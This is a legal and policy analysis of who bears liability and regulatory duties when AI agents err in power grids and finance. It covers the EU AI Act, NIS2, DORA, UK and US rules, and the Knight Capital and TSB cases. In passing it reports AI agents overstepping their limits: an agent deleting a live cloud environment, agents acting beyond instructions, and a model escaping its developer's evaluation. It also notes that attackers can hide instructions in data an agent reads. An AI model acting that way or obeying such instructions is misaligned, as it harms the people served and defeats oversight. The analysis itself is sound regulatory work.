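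The Act requires human oversight that suits the risk and the agent's level of autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A person must also be able to stop the agent "in a safe state". This is harder for an agent running a power grid than for a chatbot, because halting midway through rerouting power may leave homes disconnected or a line overloaded. The integrator therefore has to design a safe way of stopping as well as a stop button. Oversight must also be effective, and an employee with four seconds to react may not be able to provide it.

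Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that many other deployers of high-risk AI must complete before using it. The exemption makes sense for a pressure sensor, but it is harder to defend for an agent that decides which districts lose power first in a shortage, since that choice could consistently disadvantage some groups of residents.

### How an operator becomes a provider

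Article 25 can move the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the most likely of these for general-purpose agents, because they can do many things their makers never intended. Suppose the distributor buys an office agent that drafts reports and answers emails, then gives it access to the breakers. The distributor has given the same software a high-risk purpose, so the distributor becomes its provider and must carry out the risk management, testing and documentation for a system it did not build.

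In such a case, the Digital Omnibus obliges the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious vendors will presumably put that prohibition in their standard terms, which would leave the distributor with all the duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

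An integrator that builds a high-risk agent on someone else's model is in a better position. The integrator and the developer must agree in writing what information, access and help the developer will provide, and since the 2026 amendments, a breach of this duty can lead to a fine under the Act. This may give the integrator some bargaining power, but it does not raise the developer's €80,000 liability cap.

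The product liability directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, so a distributor that connected an office agent to its breakers could also become strictly liable for the resident's injury.

### Developers of general-purpose models

A model's developer has its own duties, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) notes that the original Omnibus proposal left these duties largely unchanged, and they have applied since 2 August 2025. The developer must document the model, tell integrators what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

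Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

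A flaw that could make agents at 100 distributors fail together might well be a systemic risk, unlike one agent switching the wrong breaker in one town. These duties therefore address the danger that insurers find hardest to cover.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and one of its commitments is to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. This should make it harder for a developer to claim after an accident that nobody was in charge. But the code has limited legal weight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that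 only official technical standards create a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

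The Commission's AI Office normally oversees an AI system if the same company made both the system and the model it is built on, but the Omnibus leaves infrastructure safety components to national authorities. If an agent caused an outage because its model made a bad inference, a national authority would investigate the agent and the Commission would investigate the model.

The Act also has a gap for accidents during testing. It does not cover testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A model's escape from its developer's evaluation, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, does not clearly fit either category. Much would depend on whether the developer had already released the model.

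### Reporting deadlines and fines

A provider must report a "serious incident" to the national authority. It has two days after learning of a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious incidents. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Cybersecurity law imposes separate reporting duties.

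The two-day deadline is unlikely to apply to the wrong-breaker outage. Cutting power to sixty thousand customers is a serious disruption, but the distributor reversed it in five hours. The fifteen-day deadline would probably apply instead, because of the €2.0m of damaged equipment or, if it was serious, the resident's injury. The requirement that a disruption be "irreversible" excludes most blackouts from the two-day deadline, even though an authority might want to know that soon if other distributors are running the same agent.

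The provider must investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. That rule could preserve the version of the agent that experts would need for their simulations in a negligence case.

The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this relief to somewhat larger firms. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is also €15m or 3%, whichever is higher.

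Suppose the outage happens in January 2028, a court agrees that the agent is high-risk, and the distributor is too large for the relief. The table uses assumed yearly turnovers of €300m for the distributor, €40m for the integrator and €20bn for the developer.

| Cause of the outage | Duty most likely broken | Firm | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date diagram | Supplying suitable input data | Distributor | €15m |
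| Mislabelled switch | Risk management and testing | Integrator | €1.2m |
| Bad inference by the model | Accuracy and robustness of the agent | Integrator | €1.2m |
| Bad inference that the developer knew about and hid from integrators | Giving integrators information about the model | Developer | €600m |

These are upper limits, and authorities must keep fines proportionate. A single error also does not prove that a firm broke the Act, because an agent can make a mistake even after good testing. Even so, the developer could lose far more from a Commission fine than from compensating the distributor, which would cost it only €80,000 under the contracts in the earlier example. The integrator's maximum fine of €1.2m, however, is less than the €1.72m it would pay in compensation for the same bad inference.

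### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and pressure equipment.

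The main argument for the delay is that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but leaves that term to be defined in technical standards. According to the European Parliament's research note, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Many member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and the Commission was late with its guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

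This is a good reason to postpone the accuracy requirements but a weaker reason to postpone everything. An integrator can record what its agent does and build a way to stop it without a European standard. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026. The delay also covers the months in which infrastructure companies are deciding how much authority to give their first agents, and safeguards may be harder to add once those agents are in service.

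A less obvious objection is that systems already on sale when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, including units sold later. If the integrator lawfully sells one copy of its agent in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to other distributors for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives the integrator a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including improvements to safety.

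The exemption may matter less for agents than for machines, because integrators regularly replace an agent's underlying model and an authority could treat that as a significant change. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as one.

If the standards arrive in time, another postponement would be hard to justify on the same grounds. The Commission cannot move the new dates by itself, as Linklaters notes, so any further delay would need new legislation.

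### What a breach is worth to victims

The Act gives victims no right to damages, though the injured resident could complain to the national authority. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI a right to an explanation from the deployer, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure either.

A breach of the Act's duties can help a claimant in a lawsuit, because it may trigger the product liability directive's presumption that the agent was defective. Selling an agent that nobody could stop would probably trigger the presumption. Missing logs are less certain to trigger it, because the integrator could argue that logs record accidents but do not prevent them.

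National negligence law may offer another route to compensation. In Germany, a firm that culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others can owe damages, even for purely financial loss if the statute was meant to prevent it. A German court would probably not let the businesses recover their €9.0m this way, because the high-risk duties aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than, for example, a bakery's trade.

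The Act may help victims most by making firms keep records. A court can order the integrator to disclose its test results, which should exist from December 2027. The integrator must keep its technical documentation for ten years. The minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, but the resident has three years to bring a product liability claim. If she waits a year before seeing a lawyer, both firms may have lawfully deleted the record of what the agent did.

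## NIS2 and the duties of infrastructure operators and their directors

The distributor already has regulatory duties that cover its agent, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity rules for companies that run essential services, and member states should have applied it since October 2024. It has no special rules for AI agents, but its general rules apply to an agent that can open breakers because that agent is part of the distributor's control systems.

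### Which firms NIS2 covers

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). It generally applies to firms in those sectors that have at least 50 staff, or turnover and assets both above €10m. States can include smaller firms if a failure could seriously affect public safety. Banks mostly follow a financial regulation, DORA, instead.

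The directive divides these firms into "essential" and "important" entities. Essential entities are mainly large companies in the most critical sectors, and the rest are important. Both have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities can inspect and audit an essential entity at any time, while they need some indication of non-compliance before they act against an important one. Electricity distribution is among the most critical sectors, so a distributor with a turnover of €300m is almost certainly essential.

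NIS2 may also cover the integrator. If it maintains the agent remotely for its customers, it is probably a "managed service provider", and with a turnover of €40m it would normally be an important entity. If it only sells the software and the distributor runs it, the integrator probably falls outside NIS2.

NIS2 has no category for developers of AI models. A developer that hosts its own model might count as a cloud provider, but NIS2 defines a cloud service in terms of a shared pool of computing resources that customers can administer. That definition fits rented servers better than access to somebody else's model.

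### Why an agent's mistake can be an incident

NIS2 is a cybersecurity law, but its definition of an incident includes events that no attacker caused. An incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services provided through network and information systems. An operator's first report must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act, which would make little sense if every incident were malicious. The recitals also name system failures and human error among the dangers that operators must guard against.

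The distributor could still argue that its information systems worked throughout the wrong-breaker outage, but this argument seems weak. Nobody lost any data and every screen stayed on, so only the electricity failed, and it is debatable whether electricity is a service "offered by, or accessible via" a computer system. However, NIS2 explicitly lists electricity distributors and requires them to limit the effect of incidents on the people who receive their services, and a computer in the control system sent the command that cut those people off. The distributor would have a much better case if lightning had brought down the line with no computer involved.

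Operators have to report only "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others. A five-hour power cut affecting 60,000 customers would almost certainly qualify. A 2024 Commission regulation sets exact thresholds for cloud providers, including a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. If a coding agent deleted a live cloud environment in Europe, the outage could pass that threshold before an engineer had worked out what happened.

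If a separate check blocks the agent's command before the breaker opens, the event is only a "near miss", which the distributor may report but does not have to. This is unfortunate, because near-miss reports would be the quickest way to build an accident record for grid agents.

### What Article 21 requires of an operator with an agent

Article 21 lists ten kinds of security measure in general terms, so the right-hand column below applies each one to the distributor's agent.

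| Measure | What it would mean for a switching agent |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis and security policies | Work out what the agent could do wrong with each breaker it can reach |
| Incident handling | Notice a wrong command quickly, cut off the agent's access and save its logs |
| Business continuity | Keep enough trained staff to switch lines without the agent |
| Supply-chain security | Examine the integrator's security practices and put requirements in the contract |
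| Secure purchasing, development and maintenance | Test the agent on a simulated network, and again when the model changes |
| Checks on whether the measures work | Feed the agent false readings in a simulation and see whether the safeguards stop it |
| Basic cyber hygiene and training | Teach control-room staff how the agent tends to fail |
| Cryptography | Protect switching commands so that nobody can forge or alter them |
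| Staff security, access control and asset management | Limit the agent's permissions, and keep the record of equipment up to date |
| Strong authentication and secure communications | Make staff prove their identity before they widen the agent's permissions |

Access control probably matters most, because excessive permissions played a part in both the AWS outage and the PocketOS deletion. In the wrong-breaker case, an authority could also argue that an out-of-date network diagram breaches the asset management requirement.

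The measures must be "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much room for argument. An operator may consider the cost of a measure but must also consider the state of the art, how likely an incident is, and how severe its effects on society and the economy would be. The businesses' €9.0m of lost trade therefore counts when an authority judges whether the distributor did enough, though most courts would not make the distributor pay for it.

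Interim guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives some idea of the state of the art for agents, though it does not bind EU operators. The NCSC recommends sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment), human oversight and tight access controls, as *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that each agent should have its own identity and a kill switch, and that operators should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs. The NCSC also advises operators not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. After August 2026, a distributor that gave its agent a shared password and relied on those features would have trouble calling its measures appropriate.

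### What directors must do

Under Article 20, an operator's management body, usually its board, must approve the Article 21 measures and oversee how the operator carries them out. Its members must take training that enables them to identify risks and judge security practices. States must also ensure that these members "can be held liable" if the operator breaches Article 21.

The board does not have to approve each agent. But suppose the board approved the distributor's security measures in 2025, when the agent only advised controllers, and in 2026 the engineers let the agent operate breakers and did not tell the board. The directors would then have approved measures for a different risk. Their best defence would be that nobody told them, but it would be weak because they have a duty to oversee the measures.

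National law determines who can hold directors liable, and for what, because the directive does not specify this. In Germany, directors who breach these duties are liable to their company under company law. If the distributor paid €2.8m because of an out-of-date diagram, it could try to recover the money from the directors whose poor oversight allowed the error. The injured resident and the bakery would gain no claim against the directors. Companies seldom sue their serving directors, so a claim is more likely after a takeover or an insolvency. Directors usually have insurance for this, but an AI exclusion like Berkley's could leave them to pay personally.

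Article 32 gives authorities a stronger power over the managers of essential entities. They can ask a court or other competent body to ban a chief executive temporarily from managing the company. The authority must first have tried milder measures, such as a binding instruction, and then set a deadline that the company missed, so an outage alone is not grounds for a ban. The ban ends when the company fixes the problem. For example, an authority could order the distributor to remove the agent's switching permissions until the distributor had installed a separate check on commands. The chief executive would risk a ban only by letting the company ignore both the order and the later deadline.

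Authorities can also suspend an essential entity's licence by a similar procedure. That threat is less credible against an electricity distributor, because its network must keep operating.

### How large the fines can be

Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities to at least €10m or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the maximum must be at least €7m or 1.4%. The distributor could therefore face a fine of up to €10m, since 2% of its turnover is €6m. If it belonged to a group with a turnover of €20bn, the limit would be €400m, because the percentage applies to the whole group's turnover.

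The integrator's maximum fine would be €7m if NIS2 covers it as a managed service provider. That is nearly six times its €1.2m maximum under the AI Act, which sets lower limits for smaller firms. This seems odd, since the AI Act contains much more on how an integrator should build an agent.

When authorities set a fine, they must consider how many users were affected, any economic loss, whether the company was negligent, and what it did to limit the damage. The bakery's lost trade could thus increase the distributor's fine.

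### Reporting the wrong-breaker outage

An operator reports significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to its supervisory authority. The deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the agent opens the breaker at 14:00 on a Monday, and by 14:10 the control room knows that 60,000 customers have no power.

| Latest time | Report | What the distributor could say |
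|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:10 | Early warning | It restored power at 19:00 on Monday and has found no sign of an attack |
| Thursday, 14:10 | Incident notification | First estimates of the damage, and any traces of an intruder |
| One month after the notification | Final report | The likely root cause, and what the distributor has changed |

Even the early warning may be difficult with an agent, because attackers can hide instructions in data that the agent reads, and the resulting command may look exactly like an ordinary error. The distributor only has to say what it suspects, so it can revise this in later reports. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, and the distributor can ask it for technical advice.

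The final report is harder to write because the distributor would need the integrator's test records, and probably the developer's help, to tell whether a bad diagram, a mislabelled switch or a bad inference caused the outage. NIS2 does not oblige the integrator or the developer to provide these for the distributor's report. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the integrator will have to report a serious incident separately to a different authority, so two firms with opposing interests may explain the same outage to two regulators.

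Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not by itself increase an operator's liability. This should make operators less afraid to report, but it does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. If the distributor wrote that its diagram was probably to blame, the injured resident's lawyer would want to obtain that report.

### The developer outside the operator's control

NIS2's main weakness for AI agents is that it makes the operator responsible for a system when another company controls the most important part, the model. Suppose the developer updates its model and the agent starts to misread some network diagrams. The distributor still has to manage that risk, but it cannot inspect the model and may not know that it has changed. Article 21 requires operators to consider the weaknesses of each "direct" supplier. That includes the integrator but usually not the developer, which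 tends to supply only the integrator.

The distributor could ask the integrator to use a fixed version of the model and to give notice of changes. The integrator would then have to get the same commitments from the developer, which it pays €80,000 a year. If the developer refuses, the distributor can accept the risk, buy a different agent or do without one.

There is a good argument for making the operator responsible anyway, because the distributor decides which breakers the agent can reach, and a limit on its permissions works whatever goes wrong inside the model. The same reasoning is behind the NCSC's advice not to rely on the model's own safeguards. But the argument weakens as agents get wider access, and distributors have a reason to widen it, since an agent allowed to operate only a few harmless breakers is not much use in a storm.

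It is also wasteful for 100 distributors to each examine the same model from the outside. Article 22 offers a partial solution by allowing member states, with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, to assess the risks of a critical technology supply chain together. Operators must then take the results into account, but the assessment would not require the developer to change anything.

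### The laws on resilience and connected products

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive complements NIS2 by covering dangers that are not mainly digital, such as storms, sabotage and accidents. Member states had to designate their critical entities by 17 July 2026. A designated company must assess its risks, take measures to keep its services running and report serious disruptions. It also counts as an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

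Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* reports that on 7 May 2026 the Commission took Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to transpose the CER Directive. The delay could affect the AI Act, because the Commission's draft guidelines make high-risk status depend on whether a state has designated the operator under that directive. If a state has designated no electricity distributors by December 2027, its grid agents might all fall outside the high-risk rules.

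The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, comes closer to filling the gap in NIS2 because it places duties on manufacturers of connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, as under NIS2. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

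An integrator that sells its agent as software is a manufacturer under this regulation and must take care when it builds in other firms' components. A developer that offers its model only as a cloud service is probably not a manufacturer. The regulation also focuses more on attacks than NIS2 does. The integrator would have to report a flaw in the agent that a hacker used to open the breaker, but a bad inference with no hacker involved is not an exploited vulnerability and might not count as a security incident either.

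### Late national laws and the first fines

Like the product liability directive, NIS2 depends on national laws, and few member states passed theirs by the October 2024 deadline. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that in July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties against each. That suggests the other 23 states had notified complete transposition by then. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) takes its figure from the professional services firm Aon. Until these four states finish transposing the directive, a distributor there follows older and generally weaker national rules.

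Enforcement against companies has barely begun. *Se scriu deja primele amenzi pentru firmele care nu respectă noile obligații* (Grosereanu, 2026) reports that Romania's national cybersecurity authority had started procedures for its first fines by September 2026. Romanian fines start at 1,000 lei, about €200, so the €10m maximum is a poor guide to what a typical offender will pay. No authority is known to have used NIS2 against a company over an AI agent.

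On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed targeted amendments to the directive to make its rules clearer, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. The Commission estimates that they would make compliance easier for about 28,700 companies, partly through a new category for firms slightly above medium size. They would also simplify the rules on which state supervises a company that works across borders. The proposal mainly concerns the cost of compliance, not AI agents.

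### Incident reporting in the US and the UK

The US has a narrower equivalent in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026.

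CIRCIA defines a cyber incident as something that happens to an information system "without lawful authority". The distributor had authorised its agent to operate breakers, so a mistake by the agent would probably not count, though an intrusion by another party's agent would. The same outage could therefore be reportable in Germany but not under CIRCIA in Ohio.

The UK no longer has to follow NIS2 and is replacing parts of its own 2018 rules with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures, though it brings data centres into the rules. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).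 The bill would require more technology providers to tell their customers about significant incidents. The government has also widened the test for reporting to regulators (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Members of the Lords have debated personal liability for executives (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*).

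The British government has shown more interest than NIS2's drafters in the companies in an operator's supply chain. As introduced, the bill lets regulators designate a "critical supplier" and impose duties on it, but only if it supplies an operator directly. That would cover the integrator but usually not the developer. Late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026).

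AI agents became an explicit part of the debate in October, when the AI minister warned Parliament of serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions. The minister's written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), promised a specialist team to respond to them and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. The government then proposed a clause that, according to the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power could be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer, but it would at least give a regulator access to the model that a distributor cannot inspect.

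None of these powers would make a developer pay for an outage. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government's October budget promises a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it is not yet clear whether ministers want to let victims sue software companies, give those companies new statutory duties, or both.

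## Finance: who answers when a bank's or trader's agent acts

Financial regulators license firms, and a licensed firm stays responsible for what it does through its software and suppliers. A bank cannot satisfy its supervisor by blaming the company that built its agent. NIS2 treats electricity distributors similarly, but financial rules go further by requiring certain terms in suppliers' contracts, placing some suppliers under direct oversight and, in the UK, letting regulators fine the manager in charge.

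### DORA and the bank's board

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces NIS2's main security and reporting duties for banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology suppliers remains "fully responsible" at all times for complying with DORA and other financial law.

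If a bank buys a payments agent from an integrator and the agent fails, the supervisor deals with the bank, whatever the integrator owes the bank under their contract.

Article 30 lists terms the contract must contain. The supplier must help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a "critical or important function", as a payments agent would, the bank must also obtain precise performance targets, a right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period in case it wants to leave. The supplier must warn the bank of any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed.

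These requirements give a bank more bargaining power than the distributor had, because no bank in the EU can lawfully give this kind of work to a supplier that refuses them. They reach the model's developer less reliably. If the developer is the integrator's subcontractor, the bank must assess the risk and set conditions for the subcontracting, but it must rely on the integrator to enforce those conditions.

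### Direct oversight of technology suppliers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to the whole sector. One authority then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A supplier that withholds information faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

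The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose parent groups also develop AI models, but no company that mainly develops models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

Many banks use those developers' models through one of the listed cloud companies. An overseer could examine how the cloud company hosts a model and handles outages, but probably not how another company trained the model. The overseer could therefore miss a change that made payments agents less accurate.

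### Trading algorithms and credit scores

EU rules for algorithmic trading are older and much more specific. Under the MiFID II directive and a 2017 regulation that supplements it, an investment firm must test its algorithms before using them and must block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes. It must have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm is fully responsible for these duties even if it bought the software.

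A person chosen by senior management must also approve each new trading system and each "substantial update". This works well when the firm's own programmers write the updates, but nobody at the firm can approve an unannounced change to a hosted model.

The AI Act adds little for trading or payments, because neither is on its high-risk list. The list does include credit scoring of individuals, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. From 2 December 2027, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must first assess the effects on their fundamental rights. An applicant whom the bank rejects based on the score can demand an explanation of the AI's role. Neither protection extends to critical infrastructure, so a household that an agent disconnects has a weaker right to an explanation than a rejected borrower.

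### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires a broker that sends orders directly to an exchange to have controls that block orders that look erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it generally cannot leave them to a customer or a software supplier.

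Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, became the first firm penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012 it began using new code in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy the code to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the switch turned Power Peg back on.

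Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, it made some four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight lost more than $460m.

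The SEC charged Knight, which paid a $12m penalty in October 2013. The SEC did not need to decide which programmer or technician was most to blame, because Knight, as the broker, had a duty to have controls that would catch such a mistake. Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss.

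Knight's software was ordinary automation, and investigators could trace the failure to particular lines of code. With an agent, they might never find out why it placed the orders. A working $2m position limit would have contained the loss in either case, because it applies regardless of why the orders were placed.

### What US regulators say about agents

From 2011, US banks managed the risk of faulty models under guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered statistical models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default, and regulators expected banks to have independent experts validate each one. On 17 April 2026, the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

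The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is looser than the earlier text. It states that it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but may start earlier if the business need is urgent and it adds other controls, such as limits on the model's use.

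Regulators mention generative and agentic AI only in a footnote, where they call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. They direct banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for such systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that the ordinary expectations for managing risk still apply to agents. That seems right, but those expectations do not specify how much testing an agent needs. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes regulators for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves.

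In July the agencies were still only planning to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper by the economic consultancy CRA. Leaving agents out of the guidance makes some sense, since the agencies wrote it for models that turn data into numerical estimates, and an agent that sends payments isn't doing that. But as a result, the most detailed US advice on models covers a bank's default forecasts and not the system that can move its customers' money.

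Brokers have had slightly more specific advice. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, said in 2024 that its rules apply to AI, including AI from suppliers, as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can access, log their actions and decide where a person must step in.

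The SEC has relied mainly on existing rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. Its examination priorities for 2026 include checking whether firms supervise their AI properly, in trading and other areas, but set no separate standards for agents. The Market Access Rule would still apply to a broker whose agent repeated Knight's mistake.

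### TSB and its chief information officer

The UK also holds individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must assign each main area of its business to a named person whom the regulators have approved. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach.

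The most useful precedent for AI agents is the failure of TSB's new IT platform in April 2018, which involved no AI. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, had moved its systems to a platform built and run by SABIS, a technology company in the same banking group. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately. Customers could not get into their accounts or make payments, all of TSB's branches had problems, and the bank did not return to normal until that December. It paid customers £32.7m in redress.

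In December 2022 two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65m. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, imposed £29.75m. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, imposed £18.9m. Four months later, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

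Abarca had relied on SABIS, which relied on dozens of subcontractors. Before the migration, SABIS gave TSB a written assurance about its readiness, but parts of it described what subcontractors expected to do, not what they had done. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. He should have looked harder at whether SABIS was ready and at the basis for its assurances.

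A bank manager who approves an agent could easily repeat this mistake. An integrator might write that a new version of the underlying model "should perform at least as well" as the old one. After TSB, the manager would be unwise to accept that without seeing test results, and the developer's promises to the integrator would add little assurance. The manager would be easier to defend in one respect, because TSB planned a single migration over years and could have postponed it, while an agent's supplier may update the model every few weeks.

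### "Reasonable steps" when an agent acts

The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the regulator, to review AI in retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human does, and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each.

| Level | What the human does | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Works well |
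| 2. Collaborator | Works together with AI | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | Decides after AI recommends | Works well, but may require people to challenge the AI effectively |
| 4. Approver | Authorises actions that AI has prepared | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder |
| 5. Observer | Watches AI act within set limits | Control is likely to be hard to prove |

An agent that sends payments without asking is at level 5. Mills concludes that the manager is still accountable at that level, even for model behaviour outside the firm's direct control, but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review reports that no firm asked for a different system of accountability, but firms wanted guidance on which steps would count as reasonable. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify this. He also sees a benefit in personal liability, because a company racing to adopt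 AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but its managers would find personal penalties harder to dismiss.

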